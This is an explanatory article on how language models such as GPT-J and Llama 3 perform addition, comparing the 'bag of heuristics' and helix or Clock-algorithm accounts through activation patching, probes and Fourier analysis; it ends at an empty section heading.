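# How language models do arithmetic: bags of heuristics and Fourier or helical algorithms

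## Background: where in the model a sum is computed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. After the text "36+59=", a model such as Meta's Llama 3 will usually produce "95". It does so in a single pass through the network, without writing down a carry or any other intermediate step. Its procedure for addition formed during training on general text and was not programmed by engineers. Small sums have become a test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts people can understand. A model could handle these sums by a real algorithm, by memorising many of them, or by something in between. Researchers have proposed two accounts of the procedure.

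In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that the model has no single method of addition and instead uses a "bag of heuristics". This is a set of many neurons, each of which fires for a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the score of every answer between 90 and 100, and another the score of every answer that ends in 5. Neither neuron computes the sum. The model answers 95 because the neurons' combined effect, which doesn't depend on their order, raises that number's score the most.

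Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to an algorithm. In their account, the model represents each number as a point on a helix, a shape made of one straight line and several circles, and adds two numbers by adding their angles, like adding hours on a clock face. For example, on a circle with ten positions, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Moving nine steps forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of their sum, 95.

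Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, open models with six to seven billion parameters, and each studied an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They largely agree on where in the network the addition happens and how the numbers get there.

### Remainders and waves

Dividing 95 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, written 95 mod 10 = 5. Dividing 15 or 25 by 10 leaves the same remainder. You can find the remainder of a sum from the remainders of the numbers being added. For example, in 36 + 59 = 95, the two numbers have remainders of 6 and 9, which add to 15, and 15 mod 10 is also 5.

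A wave can hold the same information. The function cos(2πa/T) repeats each time the number a grows by T, which is the wave's period. With T = 10, the wave has the same height at 5, 15 and 95. With T = 2, it separates even numbers from odd ones, and with T = 100, it completes one cycle over the numbers 0 to 99, so it follows the rough size of a two-digit number. A cosine alone can't distinguish every remainder, since for T = 10 it has the same height at 4 and at 6. Adding a sine of the same period solves this, because the two values together give the coordinates of a point on a circle, with a separate point for each remainder when a is divided by T. A Fourier feature is a part of the model's internal state that varies with a number in this way.

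### From text to answer

The model first splits its input into tokens, the units in which it reads and writes. Common words are tokens, and in these models so are small whole numbers. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J has a single token for each number up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama3.1-8B up to 999. The prompt "36+59=" is therefore four tokens, and the answer is one more. The model has to produce 95 in a single prediction, so it cannot write the 5 first and then work out the tens.

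Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 32 in Llama3-8B, and each layer adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, so the example has four, and the model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, which is the "=" sign.

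Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores the current position and those before it and copies information mainly from the ones with high scores. It cannot copy from later positions, so the stream over "36" never contains anything about 59. In principle, the model could compute the sum as early as the stream over "59" and copy the result to later positions.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron), by contrast, works within a single stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes heads, which carry information across streams, from MLPs, which process it within one. An MLP consists of neurons, 16,384 per layer in GPT-J. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, called its preactivation, and applies a nonlinear function to get an activation. It then multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the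 result to the stream. The Llama models use a gated variant, in which each activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them first put through the nonlinear function. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J because its simpler neurons are easier to interpret.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers can also compute logits from a vector in the middle of the network, or from the output vector of one neuron, and look at which tokens score highest. This method, called the logit lens, can miss information that a vector contains in a form the conversion to logits does not pick up.

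### How researchers test a component

A neuron or head may vary neatly with the numbers in a prompt and still have no influence on the answer. Activation patching tests for influence. A researcher runs the model on "21+17=" and stores its internal activations, then runs it on "36+59=" and swaps in the stored output of one component. If 38 becomes more likely and 95 less likely, the answer depends on what that component carries. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, measured this with the average of two relative changes, and Nikankin and colleagues followed them:

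effect = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(95) − P\*(95)) / P\*(95) ]

Here P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the swap. Kantamneni and Tegmark measure the change in the logit of the correct answer. They also use path patching, which separates a component's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components.

Ablation means taking a component out, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. If researchers ablate everything except a chosen set of components and the model still works, they call that set a circuit, and faithfulness is the measure of how well it works. Nikankin and colleagues divide the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, call the result NL, and compute

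faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(full model) − NL(nothing))

where "nothing" means the model with every component averaged out. A faithfulness of 0.96 is thus not the same as 96% correct answers. On any single prompt a value below 1 means that some other token has overtaken the correct one, if only slightly. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, use the same word for a plainer quantity: of the prompts that the full model gets right, the share that the reduced model gets right too.

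### The circuit both accounts share

Stolfo and colleagues were the first to trace arithmetic through models of this kind. In GPT-J, they patched every MLP and attention module at every position, using questions that covered all four operations and numbers up to 300. Three places stood out: the first MLP at the positions of the two operands, attention at the last position in layers 11 to 18, and a group of MLPs around layer 20, also at the last position. They interpreted this to mean that early layers process each number at its own position, attention brings the numbers to the last position, and the late MLPs there compute the result.

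The study's most convincing evidence comes from a control in which Stolfo and colleagues repeated the swaps with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should still matter, because the operands differ, but one that carries the result should matter very little. The early MLPs and the attention modules kept their effect. The last-position MLPs in the second half of the network lost almost all of theirs, and their share of the total effect of all MLPs fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. This share fell from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B, a smaller version of Pythia-6.9B, and from 27.8% to 4.5% when the questions to GPT-J used number words instead of digits.

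The late MLPs do something for arithmetic that isn't needed just to output a number. When Stolfo and colleagues asked GPT-J questions in which it only had to repeat a number from the prompt (how many of some object Paul has), the late MLPs' share was 8.7%. For factual questions, such as those about capital cities, it was 4.2%.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports interventions on the newer models Llama 3, Olmo 2 and Gemma 2, which again suggest that specific attention modules bring information about the operands to the final position.

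### Which heads carry the numbers

Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention module as a whole. The two main studies went down to single heads.

Llama3-8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. Nikankin and colleagues found that six of these 1,024 heads, together with all the MLPs, are enough for addition, with a faithfulness of 0.97. Subtraction and division also need six heads. Multiplication needs 20 and reaches a faithfulness of only 0.90. One combined circuit for all four operations has an average faithfulness of 0.96.

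Three heads appear in the circuit for every operation. Counting layers and heads from zero, head 21 in layer 16 copies the first operand to the last position, head 13 in layer 15 copies the second, and head 2 in layer 2 copies the operator. When Nikankin and colleagues cut off all earlier attention into the position each head copies from, performance did not change. So the information copied from "59" is about 59 alone and does not include a partial sum already computed there.

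It is, however, a richer description of 59 than the token alone. Some neurons in the first MLP respond to properties of single numbers. One fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. About 1% of the neurons in this MLP are enough to keep the circuit working.

Kantamneni and Tegmark did the corresponding analysis on GPT-J, which has 448 heads. They patched in groups of heads at the last position and compared the result with patching in all of them. Seventeen heads gave 80% of the full effect; they rounded up to 20, which gave 83.9%. They sorted the 20 into three types:

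- Eleven operand heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, attend to the two numbers and pass them on, chiefly to later MLPs.
- Five answer heads, four of them in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last position itself, take up what the MLPs have produced there and write it to the logits.
- Four mixed heads, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both and may help to form the sum.

The counts of six and 20 heads do not conflict, because they come from different models and were measured differently. One is based on the performance that remains when everything else is averaged out, the other on the performance that a group of heads can restore. The sorting of heads into types depends on the helix account, because Kantamneni and Tegmark classed a head partly by how well a helix for the operands, or one for the sum, could replace its output. The positions the heads attend to do not depend on that assumption, and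 they are consistent with the route that Stolfo and colleagues proposed.

In both studies, the attention heads contribute less to the sum than the MLPs do. In GPT-J, patching 11 of the 28 MLPs, all in layer 14 or later, gives 95% of the effect of patching all 28.

### Computation at the last token

None of this rules out useful work at the other positions. Mamidanna and colleagues tested for it by blocking as much of the information passing between tokens as they could without badly hurting Llama-3-8B's accuracy. They developed the method on sums of three numbers, where an early partial sum would be most useful.

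For the first layers they made every token "wait". Take the vector over "59" after some number of layers. They replaced it with the average of the vectors found there over many prompts in which this number is 59 and the others vary at random. The average still contains what the model does with 59 in a sum, but it contains nothing about 36. After the waiting layers came a few transfer layers in which only the last token could attend to the others. In the remaining layers it too was cut off and had to finish alone. (All tokens kept access to the start-of-text marker, without which performance collapses.)

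Llama-3-8B lost little accuracy when it had to wait through layers 0 to 14, but accuracy collapsed when the wait included layer 15. After the shorter wait, two transfer layers, 15 and 16, were enough. Under these restrictions the model kept 99.5% of its correct answers on sums of three numbers, so it is very unlikely to rely on adding the first two at an earlier token. Layer 15 also mattered in the intact model, where blocking the last token's attention to the other tokens in that layer alone caused a large drop in accuracy on every task. Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16, and the model still got 95.5% of three-number sums right. The remaining five include the same two operand-copying heads that Nikankin and colleagues had found.

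The averages come from prompts with the same operator, so they preserve whatever the operator head in layer 2 has copied. That head is therefore not a counterexample, even though it works long before layer 15.

The result is weaker for sums of two numbers. Faithfulness was 0.854 in Llama-3-8B and 0.771 in Llama-3.1-8B. The addition circuit of Nikankin and colleagues includes three more heads, in layers 5 and 14. The waiting stage would erase their input-specific contribution, which may explain part of the loss. GPT-J and Pythia did worse, at 0.647 and 0.620, and needed seven or eight transfer layers, so the claim that everything happens at the last token is too strong for these two models. The skeleton also works only for plainly stated sums. It lost nothing on "The sum of 36 and 59 is", but kept only 0.5% of the correct answers on a word problem about cookies and 0.1% on a line of Python.

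Where the studies overlap, they place the steps in similar layers:

| Model | Study | Operands reach the last position | Answer forms there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Stolfo and colleagues | attention in layers 11–18 | MLPs around layer 20 |
| GPT-J | Kantamneni and Tegmark | heads mostly in layers 9–14 | MLPs 14–18, written out by MLPs 19–27 |
| GPT-J | Mamidanna and colleagues | layers 9–16 | not localised further |
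| Llama3-8B | Nikankin and colleagues | operand heads in layers 15 and 16 | MLPs from layer 16 |
| Llama3-8B | Mamidanna and colleagues | layers 15 and 16 | not localised further |

### When the answer becomes readable

Nikankin and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the residual stream, for each layer and position. In Llama3-8B the probes succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onward, the layer in which the first operand reaches that position. In GPT-J they succeeded from layer 17 onward.

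The logit lens detects the sum at a later layer. When Mamidanna and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B, the correct number began to appear reliably among the top three tokens only around layer 24. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found a similar order in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Probes could read the digits of the sum almost perfectly some layers before the output, but the correct token ranked first only near the end.

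A probe can learn any linear readout of the stream, whereas the lens is limited to the one the model uses at its output. The gap between them therefore suggests that Llama3-8B holds the sum in some internal form for about eight layers before it becomes a clear preference for the token "95". A probe cannot show what that form is, or that the model uses the information the probe reads. The two accounts differ on what the form is and what the MLPs do with it.

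## How numbers are represented: a line and several circles

The attention heads in the addition circuit bring two vectors to the last position, one representing 36 and the other 59. If these vectors encoded only the size of each number, the MLPs there would have to add sizes. Encoding the last digit separately as well would let the MLPs compute the last digit of the answer on its own. Studies of several models have found both kinds of information, and the helix is an attempt to describe them with one formula.

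### Repeating patterns in the vectors

A token's first vector is its embedding, which the model looks up in a table before any layer runs. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each coordinate of the embedding, taken across these numbers in order, forms a sequence of 521 values. They used a Fourier transform to rewrite each sequence as a sum of waves with different periods, then measured how strong each period was over all coordinates. Four periods stood out, where none would without periodic structure: 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

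They had fine-tuned this copy of the model on addition, but the embeddings of other pretrained models showed similar peaks. (The same network had none after training on addition alone, from random weights.)

All four periods fit into 10 a whole number of times. Any quantity that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves with such periods, so we would expect these peaks if the embeddings contain the last digit in some form. Although 2.5 is not a whole number, a wave with that period takes the same value at 1, 6 and 11, so it separates numbers by their remainder after division by 5, just as a wave of period 5 does.

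Kantamneni and Tegmark found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the Fourier spectrum of GPT-J's number representations. They analysed the residual stream after the first layer instead of the embeddings, because the first MLP is important for processing numbers. The spectrum is somewhat fragile, since the peak at period 2 appears with 360 numbers but disappears with 361. A Fourier transform of N values contains only the periods N/1, N/2, N/3 and so on, and with 361 values none of these is exactly 2. They treated the spectrum as preliminary and kept period 2 because it mattered in their later tests.

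The vectors also change steadily with the size of the number. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers 0 to 99, the position of GPT-J's vectors along the first of these directions changes roughly linearly with the number. When Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360, this linear pattern broke sharply at 100. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, so their account of the helix covers only operands from 0 to 99.

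### Nine coordinates for each number

To combine the line with the waves, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the vector over a number a has the form

helix(a) = C B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. C is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in the residual stream, and it is the same for every number. With a single circle, the points would form an ordinary corkscrew. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape formed by four circles that share one line a generalised helix, and it needs up to nine dimensions.

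"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" takes the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the Fourier spectrum. It treats long periods more cautiously. The choice of 100 is partly an assumption, because it rests both on that period's strength in the spectrum and on the fact that people count in tens.

For a = 36, the coordinates follow from how far 36 steps go around each circle:

- T = 2: 18 full turns, which ends at 0°, the point (1, 0).
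- T = 5: seven full turns and a fifth of a turn, which ends at 72°, the point (0.31, 0.95).
- T = 10: three full turns and six tenths of a turn, which ends at 216°, the point (−0.81, −0.59).
- T = 100: 36 hundredths of a turn, which ends at 129.6°, the point (−0.64, 0.77).

So B(36) = [36, 1, 0, 0.31, 0.95, −0.81, −0.59, −0.64, 0.77]. Here it is next to two other numbers:

| Number | Line | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
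|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | (1, 0) | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.64, 0.77) |
| 37 | 37 | (−1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.68, 0.73) |
| 46 | 46 | (1, 0) | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.97, 0.25) |

The numbers 36 and 37 are close together on the line and the largest circle but clearly apart on the three small circles. The reverse is true of 36 and 46.

Some of this information is redundant. A number's place on the T = 10 circle gives its last digit, and the last digit determines whether the number is even and what remainder it leaves after division by 5. The smaller circles can still be useful to neurons, which read the stream through weighted sums. Even and odd digits alternate around the T = 10 circle, so no weighted sum of its two coordinates separates them. When evenness has a direction of its own, a neuron can read it with a single weight. (The T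 = 2 "circle" is really just two points, since its sine is zero for every whole number.)

The line and the T = 100 circle also overlap, because both follow the size of a number. But 0 and 99 are at opposite ends of the line and next to each other on the circle.

### Fitting the helix and patching it in

Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded GPT-J's residual stream at the first number in prompts of the form "a+b=", at every layer. They used PCA to reduce each vector to 100 dimensions, then used linear regression to find the matrix that best maps B(a) to the reduced vector. Reversing the PCA step gave C at full size. The columns of C were mostly at right angles, so the circles occupy largely separate directions. The main exception was the line and the T = 100 sine, which are hard to separate by regression because that sine is positive for numbers below 50 and negative above 50.

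A close fit would not show that the rest of the model uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it by activation patching, with the fitted vector in place of a stored one. In "21+59=", for example, they would replace the entire vector over "21" at one layer with the helix for 36 and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. If the later layers rely on what the helix contains, the rise should be nearly as large as with the real vector over "36". They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts, all of which GPT-J could answer correctly, and compared the helix with three alternatives:

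- The circle fit drops the line and keeps the four circles.
- The PCA baseline keeps only the part of the real vector that lies along the nine directions of greatest variation.
- The polynomial fit replaces the nine coordinates with a, a², a³ and so on up to a⁹.

At the best layer for each, the real vector raised the logit by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the circles by 6.83, PCA by 6.13 and the polynomial by 3.09. The helix had 86% of the real vector's effect.

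The polynomial has as many coordinates as the helix but can only fit gradual changes with size, so its low score shows that the repeating part matters. PCA is a stricter comparison because it keeps part of each number's real vector and can therefore place each number individually, whereas the helix has to place all hundred with one formula. The helix still scores higher, so some directions along which the vectors vary relatively little must be important for addition. Adding the line to the circles raises the score by only 0.38, probably because the T = 100 circle already contains the rough size.

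Several controls make it unlikely that the helix fits by chance. In one, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. The helix and the circles still outperformed PCA. In another, they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so the vector for 36 might be fitted to the coordinates of 81. The resulting fit had no relevant effect on the answer, so nine coordinates are not flexible enough to fit an arbitrary arrangement of the numbers.

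They also removed the helix directions from the residual stream and left everything else in place. GPT-J then did about as badly as when they removed the whole vector. This is strong evidence that GPT-J needs the information in those few directions to add.

The fit works equally well for the second number. It also works in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, where the helix and circle fits are better than the others for most numbers of coordinates.

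### What the helix leaves out

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the test on five other tasks. In the table, a // 5 means a divided by 5 with the remainder dropped, and in the last task the model solves an equation for x.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a // 5 | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
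| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix recovers 95% of the effect on subtraction. PCA beats it on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. The equation result is the most surprising, because the answer is just a. GPT-J evidently uses something in the vector that the nine coordinates miss when it repeats a number. The polynomial ties with the helix on division by 5, perhaps because the task mostly requires knowing the number's rough size. The scores for a mod 2 are all so close to 1 that their order means little.

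Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models use the helix for addition and may use further structure for other tasks. That seems right, but patching shows only that the helix contains most of the information the later layers need for a sum. It doesn't show how they use that information. A neuron that fires for numbers ending in 6 could get the last digit from the T = 10 circle, so the result is compatible with a bag of heuristics that takes the helix as its input.

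### Why a line is not precise enough

A simpler proposal is that models store a number as a position along one direction. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested this in two sizes of LLaMA-2 and in Mistral-7B. They gave the models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits and trained linear probes to predict each number's base-2 logarithm from the residual stream.

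The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer. But the numbers ranged from 10 to almost 10 billion, so a probe could achieve a high correlation just by detecting how many digits a number has. The probe at the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B did little more than this, predicting nearly the same value for all numbers of the same length. Probes at middle layers did much better. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number that was not in the prompt but had the same length as the true one. These did worse, so the original probes must have picked up more than length. Still, at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number.

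Zhu and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer, which can fit curves, were no more accurate than linear ones, and took this as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so. This evidence is weaker than it seems because both kinds of probe were trained to predict a number's logarithm, which hardly depends on the last digit when the number is long. A probe could therefore be almost as accurate without using any circles in the vector.

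The direction they found does affect the answer. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's residual stream along it in layers 14 to 19 during four-digit addition, the answer increased in 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, it changed from 6455 to 12515. Any larger number counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the answer's size but not that it determines the exact value. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, adapted the method to aim at a specific number in Llama 3 8B, but the model produced that number less than 1% of the time.

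Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated how well a model could add with a line alone. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit). Adding two numbers' positions on this line and taking the nearest number gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right. Small deviations from the line are enough to turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the T = 10 circle, neighbouring digits are a tenth of a turn apart, so deviations of the same size do less harm.

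### Digits as separate circles

Levy and Geva proposed that models store a number digit by digit, with one circle for each decimal place. For each place, they trained a probe that projects the residual stream onto two directions and reads the digit from the resulting angle. For 36, the units probe should give an angle of six tenths of a turn and the tens probe three tenths. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

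The probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Mistral has a separate token for each digit, which might encourage it to represent numbers digit by digit. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number up to 999, so it must have learned to represent the digits in training.

Levy and Geva also tried other number bases. Base 5 came second, well behind base 10, and the others rarely exceeded 20%. These low scores do not rule out a wave of period 2, because a base-2 probe has to get as many as 11 binary digits right and only the last digit shows whether the number is even. A single circle with 2,000 positions gave the exact number in less than 1% of cases. Neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18° apart, so the failure shows a lack of precision and not necessarily a lack of information about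 size.

The digit circles and the helix describe two-digit numbers in nearly the same way. The units circle is the T = 10 circle. The tens circle is a stepped version of the T = 100 circle, so 36 lies at 0.3 of a turn on the tens circle and 0.36 on the T = 100 circle. The two differ most at the boundaries between tens. For example, 39 and 40 are a tenth of a turn apart on the tens circle but a hundredth apart on the T = 100 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalised helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

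One of their checks gives weak evidence against a stepped circle. They fitted a T = 100 helix to GPT-J using only numbers that do not end in 3, then looked at where the omitted numbers fell. The number 93 landed between 89 and 95, as it should on a smooth circle, but they did not compare this result directly with a stepped circle.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and, at layer 3, reversed the vector along the two directions for one digit. This moves the digit halfway round its circle, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the units and hundreds, compared with 0.1% expected from a random replacement. In about half of cases the answer was at least close, for example with the digit off by one. The circles have some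 influence on the answer, but most edits failed to produce the exact number.

Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold the same information in more than one form, or may have passed some of it on before layer 3. The helix offers a specific version of the first explanation. For example, changing the last digit of 375 from 5 to 0 makes the number even, but editing only the T = 10 circle would leave the T = 2 direction still indicating an odd number.

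The models' behaviour also suggests that they represent numbers by their digits. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers is larger, using pairs below 1,000 that differ in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it compared sizes along a line, it should have been most accurate when the hundreds differed.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar in Mistral-7B, even though they argue that the model represents a number's value linearly. A probe can read the value of a number's first three digits from the vector at the third digit. When they took that vector from a prompt with 9999 and patched it into "5678" plus "1234", the answer changed from 6912 to 6932. This is the answer to 5698 plus 1234, so the patch had only changed the 7 to a 9. Patching therefore showed something the probe could not, which is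 that the model did not use the value 999 contained in the vector.

### The same waves in other models and contexts

The helix and the digit circles both fix their periods in advance. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that learns them instead. It first turns the residual stream into a list of values z₁, z₂ and so on, and then gives every number n from 0 to 999 a score:

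score(n) = z₁ A₁ sin(f₁n + φ₁) + z₂ A₂ sin(f₂n + φ₂) + …

The strengths A, frequencies f and shifts φ are the same for all inputs, and the probe picks the number with the highest score. Štefánik and colleagues tested the probe on numbers absent from its training data. The probe can score 36 even if 36 was left out, because a wave fitted to other numbers still has a definite height there. A classifier with separate weights for each number could not pass this test, because it would have no weights for numbers left out of training.

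They tested six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families on numbers in recipes, medical codes, dates and mathematical problems. This probe and an earlier sinusoidal one exceeded 80% accuracy in almost every case and 90% in most. The weak results came mainly from the first and last layers. A probe trained on all layers but one also worked on the remaining layer, with close to 100% accuracy for middle layers. So the representation of a number seems to change little between the early layers, where the model reads it, and the later layers that compute with it.

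The waves also affect the model's answers. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues shifted its residual stream towards a vector that the probe decodes as the correct result. This fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. These are the best results after tuning the size of the shift for each layer, so they don't show the intervention's typical effect.

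The evidence that different models use the same waves is good but less complete than the word "universal" suggests. Štefánik and colleagues compared the embeddings of eight models and found that the 63 strongest frequencies for number tokens were identical. They chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement. The frequencies for other shared tokens agreed much less at that count, so the overlap is specific to numbers. But in an earlier paper, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings of one model, OLMo 2 32B, deviate from the sinusoidal pattern. They said this calls into question how far the findings of Zhou and colleagues generalise. The later eight-model study does not resolve this exception because it left out models with more than 30 billion parameters for lack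 of hardware.

Sixty-three shared frequencies are also many more than the helix's four periods. Both results can be true, because telling apart a thousand numbers may take more waves than adding numbers below 100. But a probe that can use any frequency cannot show which ones a model needs to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with patching experiments, on a narrower range of numbers.

The training text matters for all these probes. In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary text also worked on bare arithmetic, but probes trained on bare arithmetic failed on ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to prompts of the form "a+b=", and Levy and Geva trained their probes on numbers alone. The directions they found may therefore not be the best ones for recovering 36 from a recipe, even if the model represents the number there with the same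 kind of waves.

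## How adding angles adds numbers: the Clock algorithm

After attention has brought 36 and 59 to the last position, the model has to combine their two points on the helix into the point for 95. This means ordinary addition on the straight part of the helix and adding angles on the circles, like hours on a clock face. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on much smaller networks.

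### Four circles and a line

A circle of period T places the number a at an angle of 360° × a/T, and full turns make no difference. On the T = 10 circle, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and the numbers at 180° on this circle are the ones that end in 5. The other circles work the same way:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Total | Property of the answer |
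|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | divisible by 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | size of about 95 |

This method involves no carrying. Since 6 and 9 add up to more than ten, the angle on the T = 10 circle goes past a full turn. The T = 100 circle needs no correction, because its angles represent the full numbers 36 and 59, not just their tens digits.

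All four periods divide 100 evenly, so two numbers 100 apart have the same position on every circle. Operands up to 99 can have a sum as high as 198, so both 95 and 195 are possible answers, and only the line distinguishes them. A rough line is enough, since it doesn't have to distinguish 95 from 94 or 96.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) copied part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state from the question "what month is six months after August?" into an addition prompt. August is the eighth month, so they expected the answer 14. This made 14 more likely, but it also raised the probability of 114, as we would expect if the circles were in place but the overall size was missing. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it answers questions about months, because the sums are always small.

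### Why the circles require multiplication

When two attention heads write vectors to the same position, the residual stream adds them. This is enough to add numbers on the line, but it gives the wrong result on the circles. On the T = 10 circle, 36 is the point (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is the point (0.81, −0.59). Their sum is (0, −1.18), which points to 270°, halfway between the two angles. The correct point for 95 is (−1, 0), at 180°.

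Two standard identities give the correct point:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x = 216° and y = 324°, they give

cos(x + y) ≈ (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1

sin(x + y) ≈ (−0.59)(0.81) + (−0.81)(−0.59) = 0

Every term is a product of one coordinate of 36 and one coordinate of 59. No weighted sum of the coordinates can replace these products, because changing 59 to 60 would shift the sum by the same amount whatever the first number is, while one more step around a circle moves the point in a direction that depends on where it already is.

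Some part of the network therefore has to multiply, at least approximately. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by scores that also depend on the input. A gated neuron, as in the Llama models, multiplies two weighted sums. GPT-J's simpler neurons have no built-in multiplication, but several of them can approximate it, because xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and a few neurons can approximate a square. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a network that approximates squares this way.

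### From angles to a token

The model still has to turn the angles into a score for each possible answer. In the standard version of the Clock, the output vector for each candidate c contains c's own position on every circle. The logit measures how well these positions match the ones in the residual stream. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) derives the result for a small network. In terms of periods, it is

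logit(c) ≈ sum over all periods T of A(T) × cos(2π(a + b − c)/T)

where A(T) is the weight of each circle. For the correct answer, a + b − c is zero and every cosine has its maximum value of 1. The table shows some candidates for 36 + 59 if all four circles have a weight of 1:

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
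| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The T = 100 circle alone could in principle distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99, but it gives 94 a score of 0.998 and 95 a score of 1, so a tiny amount of noise could reverse their order. The small circles make this gap much larger. They don't separate 95 from 85, which fits GPT-J's tendency to be wrong by exactly ten.

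### Origins in small networks

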